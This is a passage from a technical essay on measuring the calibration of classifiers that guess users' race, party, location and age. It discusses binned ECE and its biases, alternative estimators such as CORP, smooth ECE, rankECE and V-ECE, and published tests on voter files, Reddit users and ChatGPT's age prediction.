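Binned ECE can be zero for a miscalibrated classifier, as Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. This can happen when opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. Narrower bins help if those errors occur at different scores, but not if users with the same score come from subgroups with opposite errors. Binned ECE misses the second case because it is a special case of multicalibration with everyone in one subgroup, as Futami and Ishida (2026) show in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*.

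The choice of bins made little difference in the invented test. All the gaps have the same sign, so merging the five bins into one would leave the ECE at 0.075. The choice often matters more with real data. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

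Tiny changes in the scores can affect the ECE as much as changes in the bins. Suppose every user scores 0.5 for "conservative" and half of them are conservative, so the ECE is 0. Now raise the conservatives' scores to 0.501 and lower everyone else's to 0.499. All the users at 0.501 are conservative and none of those at 0.499 are, so the ECE jumps to 0.499. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) study these jumps in general. Scores rarely all have the same value, but the example shows that the ECE can be large even when moving each score by 0.001 would restore perfect calibration.

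Papers also use "ECE" for different quantities. Many square the gaps, which gives large errors more weight. In the invented test, the squared gaps average 0.0064, which corresponds to the reliability term of the Brier score. Some papers report this average and others report its square root, 0.08. The same test can therefore have an "ECE" of 0.0064, 0.075 or 0.08, and readers can't compare published values without checking the definitions.

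### Why small samples look miscalibrated

Suppose a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, and n test users with that score fall into one bin. The share who belong to the group will rarely be exactly 80%. Its standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), and a normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap is therefore about

√(2/π) × √(0.16/n),

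which is 0.07 with 20 users and 0.007 with 2,000. The true gap is zero in both cases, so a minority with 20 test users would look ten times worse calibrated than a majority with 2,000, even if the scores were equally good for both.

The bias is worst when calibration is perfect, which Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) call paradoxical in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. If the true gap is 0.2, some samples show a larger gap and others a smaller one, so the errors roughly cancel over many tests, but if the true gap is zero, an error in either direction counts as miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier, with confidences modelled on those of a real image classifier, and computed its ECE from 200 cases at a time in 15 bins of equal width. Across a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically large.

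Adding bins raises the ECE that a calibrated classifier gets by chance. For 200 users who all score close to 0.8, its expected ECE is about 0.02 with one bin, 0.05 with five equally filled bins and 0.09 with fifteen. But with too few bins, opposite errors within a bin cancel. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, so there is no general reason to use the customary 15. With two groups, 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1 are an especially odd choice for the top guess, because its probability is always at least 0.5 and seven of the bins are therefore always empty.

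Because of this bias, even a calibrated classifier would have an expected ECE of about 0.048 on the invented test's five bins, and roughly one such test in fifteen would give 0.075 or more. The ECE is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier is miscalibrated.

The signed error is much stronger evidence of miscalibration than the ECE. The confidences add up to 157 expected correct guesses, but the classifier made 142. That shortfall of 15 is about 2.7 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy partly cancel in the signed error, whereas the ECE adds up their absolute values. This advantage disappears if a classifier is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others, because those real gaps cancel too.

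### Remedies and their costs

**Equal-mass bins.** An evaluator can put the same number of users in every bin, such as 40 in each of five bins for the invented test. Roelofs and colleagues found consistently lower bias with such bins than with bins of equal width. But where users are scarce, a bin can cover a wide range of scores, which makes opposite errors more likely to cancel. The result can also depend on how the software splits tied scores, as when 60 users score exactly 0.8 and a bin holds only 40. Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute most of the instability that remains with equal-mass bins to such ties.

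Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the share of correct predictions never falls from one bin to the next. In a test of choosing among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers, using this estimate led to the best choice for seven classifiers, while using the standard ECE did so for three. The researchers judged which method was best using curves they had fitted to the data, so the comparison is informative but not conclusive. The binning rule also assumes that accuracy rises with confidence.

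**Bias-corrected estimates** subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. The calculation is easiest with squared gaps. In a bin of n users, where a is the share classified correctly, the chance part is about a(1 − a)/(n − 1). In the test's 0.5–0.6 bin, that is 0.25/19, or 0.013, which is more than the squared gap of 0.0025. Over all five bins, the squared gaps average 0.0064 and the chance parts average 0.0052. The difference is 0.0012, so the correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.08 to 0.034.

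The correction is right on average over many tests, but here the result is a small difference between two noisy numbers. The signed error suggests that the true figure is larger than 0.034. In other small tests, the corrected average is negative. The formula also divides by zero when a bin has only one user. *h-calibration* (2025) uses the correction only with equal-mass bins, because equal-width bins may contain too few cases.

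To get a bootstrap interval, the evaluator draws 200 users at random from the 200 tested, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ECE. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method is easy to apply to any estimator, but it is unreliable for the ECE. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) that bootstrap intervals contain the true value too rarely, especially when the true error is small. One reason is that redrawing adds new chance gaps to those already in the sample.

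Sun and colleagues instead derive an interval for the squared calibration error from a bias-corrected estimate. This requires no resampling, but the interval's guarantee holds only as the sample grows large. They suggest that if the interval includes zero, a developer can argue that the classifier is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on that test data. This claim is fair only if the developer also reports the sample size, because a test on 20 users can easily miss a serious error. In a very large test, almost any real classifier shows a detectable error, so the size of the error matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

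The signed error is easier to handle because it is a plain average, and the bootstrap works well for averages. In the invented test, its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.14.

**CORP diagrams.** The method of Dimitriadis and colleagues determines the bins from the data. It assumes that the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts users by score and merges neighbours wherever their outcomes violate that assumption. Suppose five users, from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means membership. The second user's outcome is higher than the third's, so the algorithm merges these two and gives both a frequency of 0.5. The estimates are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Merged users appear on the diagram as a flat step, which can be read as a bin.

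Two people with the same data always get the same CORP diagram, which is an advantage over hand-picked bins. They can add a consistency band around the diagonal, showing where a calibrated classifier's curve would probably fall, or a confidence band around the estimated curve. The diagram also comes with a measure of miscalibration, which is how much the average score on a rule such as Brier's improves when the estimated frequencies replace the classifier's original scores.

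The method assumes that the curve rises, so it would smooth over a real dip, for instance if a classifier were right less often at 0.9 than at 0.8. The bands also assume that users are independent, which may be false if many of them come from the same forum. Halving the error of the curve takes about eight times as many users when scores are continuous, compared with four times when the classifier gives only a few distinct scores.

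Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average. At each point on the score axis, it averages the differences between outcomes and scores, giving more weight to users with nearby scores. An algorithm sets the width of the average, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it. Small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the result, and a low value means that small adjustments to the scores would make the classifier calibrated. In one of their illustrations, the same data gave an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a smooth ECE of 0.138 ± 0.016.

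Smoothing can average away sharp local errors, and smooth ECE computed over the whole population never exceeds the true ECE. If one classifier's smooth ECE is lower than another's binned ECE, that is therefore not evidence that the first is better calibrated.

### Which estimator to prefer

No estimator is accurate for every possible classifier. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a result that quantifies this for the squared error. If a classifier's scores cover some range around a value c, then for any estimator there is a population for which its average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 at c = 0.5. Collecting more users doesn't remove this error. When every user has a different score, the data can't distinguish a population where half the users at each score are conservative from one where the share alternates between all and none across very small differences in score. Real classifiers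 hardly ever behave like that, and estimators rely on the assumption that they don't.

Chatterjee and Barber's own estimator, rankECE, makes this assumption about neighbouring users only. It sorts users by score, subtracts each user's score from the outcome, multiplies each difference by the next user's, and averages the products. Take neighbours who both score about 0.8. The product is 0.04 if both belong to the group, −0.16 if only one does, and 0.64 if neither does. If 80% of such users belong, the products average 0. If only 60% do, they average 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap between the score and the true rate.

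RankECE needs no bins and doesn't systematically overestimate the error, but it is noisy in small samples because it compares each user only with the nearest ones. If the classifier in the invented test were calibrated, its rankECE would still vary by about 0.012 from test to test, almost twice the average squared gap of 0.0064. RankECE seems better suited to thousands of users than to hundreds.

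*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) still described it as unclear how to compare estimators and find the best one for a limited sample. Berta, Braun and colleagues have since run the most direct comparison, in *V-ECE* (2026). They took 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, with between 915 and 10,177 test cases each. To know the true error, they fitted a model of how often each score was right and drew new outcomes from it. They then ran 17 estimators on the new outcomes and compared the results with the true error.

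V-ECE uses separate users to predict the direction of an error and to measure its size. The evaluator fits a model on four fifths of the test users to predict whether scores of a given size are too high or too low. For each remaining user, the evaluator takes the score minus the outcome if the model predicts that the score is too high, and the outcome minus the score if it predicts that the score is too low. The evaluator repeats this with each fifth held out in turn, then averages the results over all users. If the model gets every direction right, the estimate equals the true ECE on average. Wrong directions lower the estimate, so V-ECE tends to underestimate ECE. The same procedure can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

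A version of V-ECE with a simple correction model estimated the ordinary ECE most accurately, by a small margin. The default version tied with plain binned ECE using 15 equal-mass bins and did better than 11 other estimators. One of these was smooth ECE, which was at a slight disadvantage because it estimates a somewhat different quantity. Most of the estimators that fitted and measured the error on the same users overestimated it in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE.

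With 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators of full calibration error. Its estimate was typically 72% of the true error, while the only established method in the comparison overestimated the error in 99% of trials. Full calibration is therefore somewhat easier to test than one would expect from counting users in bins, though the estimates are still rough.

Berta and colleagues concede that many of their two-class models were already well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, and that other kinds of data may behave differently. Their smallest test was also more than four times the size of the invented one. Still, their results, like those of Roelofs and colleagues, favour equal-mass bins. For a two-group test with a few hundred users, a handful of equal-mass bins and a signed error are a sensible default. V-ECE is worth the extra work when there are more users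 or groups.

### What a report should state

A report should begin by describing who the test users were, how the evaluator found them and how they reported their group. It should specify whether the test concerned the top guess or one group's score, because the direction of an error means something different in each case. It should also give the ECE formula, how the evaluator chose the bins and the number of users in each. The ECE should come with an interval, or at least with the value expected from a calibrated classifier in a test of the same size. The report should also give the direction of the error overall and for each bin.

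A report on the invented test would say that 200 users of the service had stated whether they were conservative. The classifier's top guess was right for 71% of them, but its mean confidence was 78.5%, so it was overconfident by 7.5 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 14). The ECE was 0.075 over five equal-width bins of 20 to 50 users, where a calibrated classifier would average about 0.048. The clearest error was in guesses with a confidence above 0.9, where 84% were right instead of the expected 95%.

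## Measured calibration for race, party, place and age

A calibration result applies to the people tested and to the records the evaluator used to identify their groups. If either changes, a classifier that passed one test can fail the next, even if its scores stay the same.

### The population behind a score

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of whom belong to a group. (These figures are invented, like all those below unless a source is named.) A perfectly calibrated classifier gives 100 users a score of 0.20 for that group, so 20 of them are members and 80 are not. An evaluator wants equal numbers of members and non-members in the test, so she keeps all 100 members and draws 100 of the 900 non-members at random. The test then includes all 20 members who scored 0.20 but only about 9 of the 80 non-members who did. The observed share of members at that score is now 20 out of 29, or about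 69%, which makes the calibrated score look far too low.

The general rule is easiest in odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

If a group's share rises from 10% to 50%, its base-rate odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so the odds of every score are multiplied by nine. A score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, which become 2.25, a probability of 0.69. With more than two groups, one multiplies each group's score by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

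The correction assumes that members and non-members in the new population resemble their counterparts in the old one. A test sample drawn at random within each group meets this assumption by design. The assumption may fail on another service, because conservatives on a hunting forum probably write differently from conservatives on a parenting forum. If the group's share of the new population is known, the corrected scores should average to that share. A mismatch means that something other than the base rate has changed, but the average can also match because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

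An evaluator with a balanced test can also weight the users instead of adjusting the scores. Counting each non-member nine times restores the original mix and brings the observed frequency back to about 20%. But 9 people then represent 80, so the result is noisier than expected for a test of this size.

### The record behind a score

As Dana's case showed, a score can be well calibrated for one meaning of "conservative" and badly calibrated for another. An evaluator therefore has to choose the record that fits how the system will use the guess. Self-description seems better for a chatbot that adjusts its examples, and registration seems better for a campaign that wants to know who can vote in a primary.

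Records of self-reported race are also incomplete. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) tested race predictions against the race North Carolina voters gave on their registration forms. Of about 8.8 million voters, they excluded 2.3 million who had not stated a race and some 139,000 who had chosen "Other", leaving fewer than three quarters of the state's voters. If people who skip the question have less typical names or live in more mixed neighbourhoods, the scores could be worse for them, and the test would not detect this. Dong and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that people don't always report the same race from one year to the next.

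When users haven't reported their own group, someone else can label them, but the labeller's mistakes then count against the classifier. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, had an AI agent search the web for the race of 108 US local officials from a hand-labelled dataset. The agent flagged four officials whose labels turned out to be wrong, an error rate of about 4%. Label errors distort measured calibration most for confident guesses. With two groups and 4% of labels switched at random, perfectly calibrated guesses at 95% confidence appear to be right only 91.4% of the time, which makes them look overconfident by almost 4 points.

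Coders' errors need not be random, either. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults to predict how different groups would rate the same image. Sirotkina argues that a single agreed label mostly reflects whichever group was best represented among the coders. The study covers reactions to images, not users' groups, but the same concern applies to any panel paid to decide which Reddit users "sound conservative".

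### Race from names

The most direct comparison of calibration across different kinds of group classifier is Dasanaike's, published in October 2026. The record is again the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina report at registration. Dasanaike compared three sources of probabilities for Florida voters:

- GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.16 and were overconfident.
- BISG, which combines surname and place, had an ECE of 0.10.
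- A logistic classifier had an ECE of 0.03. It takes in an embedding of the name (a list of numbers that represents the text), and Dasanaike trained it on labels from a language model, with no self-reports.

The third result is surprising because the training did not guarantee that the classifier's probabilities would match self-reports. Such a classifier learns how often a language model labels people with similar names Black or Hispanic, which can differ from how often they are. Its probabilities nevertheless matched self-reports in Florida, and it was similarly well calibrated in North Carolina, with accuracy approaching BISG's.

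BISG's figure of 0.10 is harder to interpret because it depends on the racial mix of the test sample. For the accuracy tests, Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters from each state, 2,500 from each of four racial groups, although about 60% of voters in both states are White. The calibration test used "a sample of Florida voters". If that sample was also balanced by race, the test penalizes BISG for correctly assuming Florida's actual racial mix.

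Balancing a sample by race can make BISG's scores badly miscalibrated. Suppose BISG gives a voter 0.6 for White and 0.4 for Black, and both scores are right for the state. White voters fall from 60% of the state to 25% of a balanced sample, while Black voters rise from, say, 15% to 25%. Multiplying each score by the change in share gives 0.25 for White and 0.67 for Black, or 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling. In the balanced sample, BISG's 0.6-confidence guess of "White" would be right for only 27% of such voters.

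The logistic classifier would benefit instead if its training sample had the same racial mix as the test. GPT-4o was given no base rate, since the prompt for the accuracy tests included a name and a county but no population shares. The three figures are thus good evidence that a small classifier can produce calibrated probabilities for people like those it was trained on, but much weaker evidence that BISG is miscalibrated for Florida's actual electorate. Weighting the test voters by their race's share of the electorate would show whether it is.

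GPT-4o was better than BISG at discrimination, though. Its average precision, a measure of discrimination that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for Black voters in Florida, compared with 0.77 for BISG. GPT-4o's scores rank voters better but are miscalibrated, which a sample of labelled voters would be enough to correct. Many models don't provide such scores. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the Google model that was most accurate in the main test, doesn't return token probabilities, for example.

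Recall is the share of a group's members whom the classifier labels correctly. Because it looks at one group at a time, the mix of the sample doesn't affect it. In Florida it varied a great deal:

| Recall in Florida | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 88.4% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 72.2% | 91.6% | 61.6% |
| BISG with first and middle names | 91.5% | 67.0% | 93.1% | 60.4% |
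| BISG with surname only | 86.8% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 48.5% |

Although all four methods had voters' locations down to the county, BISG with surnames alone missed more than half of Black and Asian voters. An overall ECE of 0.10 or 0.03 does not show differences like these.

Some language models label far more people White than any plausible base rate would justify. Dasanaike tested 35 models on balanced samples from four states. GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning labelled 91% of voters White and classified 33% of voters correctly, compared with 73% when reasoning was off. Three other OpenAI models lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy with more reasoning, largely because they also labelled too many voters White, while Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.5 gained about 2. A calibration figure for a language model therefore applies only to the model and reasoning setting tested.

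### Undercounts in a commercial voter file

Dong and colleagues studied a national voter file sold by TargetSmart, which gives each voter a probability for each of five racial categories. Most voters also have a single label, the category with the highest probability. The researchers labeled the remaining voters the same way.

Among the 6.4 million North Carolina voters in the test, 1,447,516 reported being African-American. The labels undercounted this group by 28.2%, or more than 400,000 people. They also undercounted Asian voters by 20.1%, Hispanic voters by 14.9% and Native American voters by 32.8%, and overcounted White voters by 10.1%.

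Dong and colleagues split the undercount of African-Americans into two parts. Adding up the probabilities gives a total 16.3% below the group's actual count, because the probabilities are miscalibrated. Assigning each voter to their most likely group instead lowers the total by a further 11.9% of the actual count, which brings the shortfall to 28.2%. The paper's abstract describes the 28.2% as percentage points, but it is a percentage of the group's own count. As a share of the voters tested, African-Americans fall from 22.7% to about 16.3%, a drop of 6.4 points, of which 3.7 come from miscalibration and 2.7 from assigning voters to a single group.

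The 3.7 points are the signed error of the African-American score, which is 0.037 too low on average. The ECE can't be smaller than the size of the signed error, so it is at least 0.037 for this score, whatever bins are used. The signed error doesn't show where on the scale the scores are wrong. Scores that are slightly too low for everyone and scores that are far too low for a few hundred thousand people would both produce it.

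The researchers also compared ways of turning the same probabilities into labels. For the last column below, they added up the absolute differences between each group's share of the labels and its self-reported share.

| Rule | Correct labels | Distance from self-reported shares |
|---|---|---|
| Top guess | 84.4% | 0.150 |
| Top guess, only if it scores at least 0.8 | 92.8% of those labelled | 0.352 |
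| Random draw using the scores | 77.6% | 0.074 |
| Matching | 84.1% | 0.074 |

Requiring a score of 0.8 makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it leaves 32% of voters unlabelled and distorts the totals more than the other methods do. It disproportionately drops minority voters, so the labelled file is whiter than it would be if every voter were given their highest-scoring race.

Matching chooses all the labels together, finding the most probable set whose totals equal the sums of the scores. For example, if two voters each score 0.5 for the same two groups, matching can assign one voter to each group. This removes the undercount due to labelling but lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. The remaining distance of 0.074 comes from the scores. A better classifier would reduce it, and so would matching to the true shares where an outside source gives them.

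Matching works well for a voter file but badly for a chatbot, because whether Dana counts as conservative would depend on who else was in the batch. That is hard to defend as a reason for giving her one answer rather than another.

Most states have no self-reports to test against, but researchers can still compare the labels with the summed scores. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels gave a smaller share of voters of colour than the summed scores did. The exceptions were New Mexico and Hawaii, and Hawaii's largest group is Asian. Better calibration alone would not have prevented this gap. Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with public models whose totals for White and African-American voters were right, and top guesses still undercounted voters of colour.

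### Party and culture

For party, the available tests measure calibration less directly. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's 1-to-5 ratings rank its guesses about party usefully, but the share of correct guesses at each rating would change with the mix of Republicans and Democrats, and probably with the record.

Analysts also use race scores to estimate how far groups differ in party, but a well-calibrated classifier can still get these gaps wrong. Dasanaike used the logistic classifier, which had an ECE of 0.03, to estimate the gap in Democratic registration between White voters and each of three minorities in two states. The method drew each voter's race at random from the classifier's probabilities 500 times and built an interval from the results. None of the six intervals contained the true gap, and the estimates were off by 24.5 points on average. Estimates of the gaps in turnout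 and neighbourhood income were closer, with an average error of 6.6 points, but only five of the twelve intervals contained the true gap.

A small example shows how calibrated scores can do this. One hundred people score 0.6 for group A and 60 of them belong to it. Another hundred score 0.2 and 20 of them belong. In both sets, 80% of A's members are Democrats, compared with 40% of everyone else, so the true gap is 40 points. The first set contains 64 Democrats and the second 48. Weighting each person by the score gives

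- (0.6 × 64 + 0.2 × 48) / 80 = 60% Democrats in group A, and
- (0.4 × 64 + 0.8 × 48) / 120 = 53% among everyone else.

The estimated gap is less than 7 points. Within each set, members and non-members have the same score, so the calculation treats them as having the same politics.

Comparing the two sets recovers the true gap. Membership rises by 40 points between them and the share of Democrats by 16, so the gap is 16 divided by 0.40, or 40 points. This works only if a person's score is unrelated to party within each group. In Dasanaike's test, BIRDiE, a correction developed by McCartan and colleagues, relied on a similar assumption, that name and place are irrelevant once race is known. It gave the most accurate party gaps but overestimated the gaps in turnout and neighbourhood income, which plainly do depend on place.

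Simple labels from Gemini did better than the logistic classifier's probabilities in both comparisons, with average errors of 10.8 points for party and 2.1 for the rest. Gemini was also the more accurate classifier, so this is consistent with the earlier finding that labels distort disparities. The result also means that an analyst can't choose between two classifiers on ECE alone.

For religion, caste and ethnicity outside the United States, Dasanaike's tests measure accuracy and totals. In Lebanon, where the voter file records religious sect, Gemini identified 66.5% of voters correctly in a sample with equal numbers from seven sects. The figure was 97.2% for Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, and 34.2% for Greek Catholics, whose names overlap with those of other Christians. To be calibrated for both groups, Gemini's confidence would have to average much higher for Armenian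 Orthodox voters than for Greek Catholics.

In six other countries, Dasanaike labelled names from the voter rolls and compared each group's total with the census or other official figures. Gemini's estimates of each religion's share in India were off by an average of 0.3 percentage points. It put Armenia's Yezidi minority at 1.0%, compared with 1.2% in the census. But it labelled 24.7% of Ugandans as Baganda, the largest group, compared with 16.5% in the census, and it identified almost none of Costa Rica's Indigenous people, who mostly have Spanish names. The models tended to assign ambiguous names to the largest group, much as happened with the top guesses in the American voter file.

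A correct total is only weak evidence that the individual guesses are right, because opposite mistakes cancel. The records also cover different people, since a voter roll lists registered adults and a census includes children.

### Place

Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, report the most thorough calibration test of the four works here. ISAAC contains 527 million Reddit posts about social groups, each with an estimate of where its author lives. A classifier makes this estimate from the author's words, the forums they post in and the hours at which they post. It first predicts whether the author lives in the United States, then predicts one of 51 US jurisdictions (the states and Washington, DC) or one of four world regions. Region is a loose stand-in for nationality or culture, but none of the four works gives an ECE for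 anything closer to either.

| Decision | Test users | Correct | ECE, all test users | ECE, released labels | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US or elsewhere | 11,875 | 91.5% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| World region | 5,102 | 88.1% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| US state | 6,413 | 75.4% | 0.57 | 0.52 | none released |

The "released labels" column covers only the guesses that pass the classifier's thresholds. The classifier assigns a user a location only if the first decision scores more than 0.60, and a state or region must also lead the runner-up by a set margin.

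This classifier was too cautious at every level, unlike GPT-4o in the race test. Its guesses about users' states were right 75% of the time, but because its confidence was always too low, an ECE of 0.57 implies an average confidence of only about 0.18. A chatbot that adapted to a user's state only when confidence was 0.6 or above would hardly ever adapt. For the same reason, the classifier's own threshold of 0.60 is stricter than it looks.

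Hemmatian and colleagues trace the problem to how they built the classifier. It mixes the outputs of separate models, and they chose the mixture that most often ranked the correct place first, which constrains the order of the scores but not their size. They also trained it to give every state equal weight, regardless of how many users lived there. That should raise scores for small states and lower them for large ones, by the odds rule above. In the final labels, Wyoming has 4.6 times as many people as its population would suggest, and New Jersey has about half as many. Equal weighting may explain part of this, though Hemmatian and colleagues stress that the overrepresented states are distinctive and that New Jersey shares a metropolitan area with a neighbour.

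For the first two decisions, accuracy did rise with confidence, from 78% at the lowest confidences to 97% at the highest for the US decision, and from 53% to 92% for world regions. The researchers could therefore correct the scores with isotonic regression, the same merging of neighbours that produces a CORP diagram. They fitted the correction on one set of users and tested it on another, where the ECE fell to about 0.01.

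This kind of correction would not help with the state scores. Accuracy stayed between 73% and 83% at every confidence level, so a correction would give nearly everyone the same score. That score would be calibrated, but it would no longer separate the safer guesses from the riskier ones. Hemmatian and colleagues advise treating each state label as a plain category with a known error rate.

The location labels are the weak point of this test. Reddit doesn't ask where people live, so the researchers searched for users who had said so in a post and extracted the place automatically. When they checked a sample by hand, 46 of 51 state labels were right, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes about states may be errors in the labels.

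A more serious problem is that everyone in the test had disclosed a location, which most Reddit users never do. To imitate users who don't, the researchers deleted the names of cities, states and countries from the test users' posts. Accuracy for states fell from 75% to 48%, while accuracy for the US decision barely fell. The researchers released one correction for users who mention places and another for users who don't, and recommend the second by default. This is a good solution to a problem most evaluators ignore, although people who never mention where they live may differ from people whose mentions were deleted. The researchers did not check calibration within subgroups, so the figures of 0.01 are averages over everyone.

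### Age

ChatGPT's age prediction determines which version of the product a person gets. When OpenAI began rolling it out widely in January 2026, the company listed signals such as how long the account had existed, the times of day it was active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections meant for under-18s. An adult given these protections by mistake can restore full access by confirming their age, for instance with a selfie checked by Persona, an identity-verification company.

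Defaulting to the restricted version is sensible when a user's age is in doubt, but if the age scores are overconfident, more under-18s will get the adult version than the scores imply.

Appeals can't reveal how many minors were classified as adults, because a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to complain. Counting appeals measures only the less dangerous error, which is restricting adults, and probably undercounts it. If 300 of 1,000 restricted users prove that they are adults, then at least 30% of the restrictions were mistaken, and probably more, since some adults won't bother to appeal.

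A calibration test would need verified ages for a random sample of users at every score, including users the system confidently treats as adults. Stated age would be a poor substitute for verified age because it is one of the signals the system uses. If a teenager claims to be 25, the claim pushes the score towards "adult", and the test would then wrongly count an "adult" guess as correct.

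## Calibration within a group and accuracy among its members

An evaluator who asks whether a classifier is calibrated for minority users may mean any of three things. Suppose a chatbot estimates both whether a user is Asian American and whether the user is a Democrat.

Someone who asks whether a classifier is calibrated for a minority group may be asking about the score for that group. Class-wise calibration means, for example, that 30% of all users who score 0.3 for "Asian American" are Asian American. It covers everyone with that score, whatever their group. The 16.3% shortfall in the summed scores for African-American voters in North Carolina was an error of this type.

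They may instead be asking whether predictions of something else, such as party, are calibrated among minority users. This is subgroup calibration, and it requires, for example, that 70% of the Asian American users who score 0.7 for "Democrat" be Democrats. If Y = 1 for Democrats, G = 1 for Asian Americans and h(X) is the party score, the condition is P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p, G = 1) = p. A classifier can fail it while being calibrated overall. Suppose 900 majority users and 100 minority users all score 0.6 for "Democrat", and 558 of the majority users and 42 of the minority users are Democrats. (These figures are invented, as are all those below without a named source.) The score is right for the 1,000 users as a whole, since 600 are Democrats, but it is 18 points too high for the minority and 2 points too low for the majority.

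Researchers may also take only the users who really are Asian American and compare the classifier's confidence about their ethnicity with how often its guess is right. This comparison doesn't test calibration, despite its resemblance to subgroup calibration, because the attribute that defines the subgroup is also the one the classifier predicts.

### A calibrated classifier that seems to fail the minority

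A service has 1,000 users, and 100 of them belong to a minority group. A classifier gives each user one of three scores for membership in that group.

| Score | Users | Members | Non-members | Top guess | Confidence | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 760 | Non-member | 0.95 | 760 (95%) |
| 0.2 | 150 | 30 | 120 | Non-member | 0.8 | 120 (80%) |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Member | 0.6 | 30 (60%) |

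Every score is exact, and so is every confidence. The picture changes when an evaluator sorts the same guesses by the users' true group.

| Users | Right guesses | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 members | 30% | 80% |
| 900 non-members | 97.8% | 92.2% |

An evaluator who saw only the members' row would conclude that the classifier is overconfident by 50 points for the minority. The non-members' row alone would suggest that it is slightly underconfident for everyone else. The two gaps cancel because 50 points for 100 people and 5.6 points for 900 people both equal 50 guesses.

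The gaps arise from keeping only the true members. The classifier guesses "non-member" for all 800 users who score 0.05, and 760 of those guesses are right. Keeping only the true members leaves the 40 wrong guesses and discards all the right ones. At a score of 0.6, it leaves the 30 right guesses and discards the 20 wrong ones. Among true members, the guesses at any given score are therefore either all right or all wrong, and only a confidence of 100% could match that. A classifier would have to give every member a score of 1 to pass this comparison at every score.

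Statisticians have studied the same mistake in other kinds of forecast. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) cite Murphy and Winkler's observation that one can group a record of forecasts and outcomes in two ways. Grouping by forecast and looking at the outcomes shows calibration, while grouping by outcome and looking at the forecasts shows something closer to discrimination. A forecast can discriminate perfectly and still be uncalibrated.

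Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. A second, the "extremist", added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all observations, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the largest 5% of observations, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

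*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler case from a supermarket. A sales forecast can't be negative, so every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Tichy recommends grouping items by predicted sales and checking the average number sold in each group.

A developer whose classifier is judged by the members' row can improve the result by inflating its scores. If the 150 users who score 0.2 get 0.55 instead, the classifier labels them members. It then correctly labels 60% of true members, with a mean confidence of 72.5%, so the apparent overconfidence falls from 50 points to 12.5. But those 150 scores are now badly wrong, and mistaken guesses double from 90 to 180.

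The 30% is still worth reporting as the classifier's recall for the group. Of the original classifier's 90 mistakes, 70 concern members, who are only a tenth of the users. It misjudges 70% of members and 2% of non-members. If the chatbot's default answers suit the majority, 70% of members get answers meant for other people. Better calibration can't reduce this harm because the scores are already calibrated.

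More information about the users would help, and so would asking them. The developer could also keep the scores unchanged and label every user who scores 0.2 or higher as a member. That finds 60 of the 100 members instead of 30, but it mislabels 140 non-members instead of 20. Finding 30 more members while mislabeling 120 more non-members makes sense only if missing a member does at least four times as much harm as mistaking a non-member for one.

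### Rare groups and rebalanced training data

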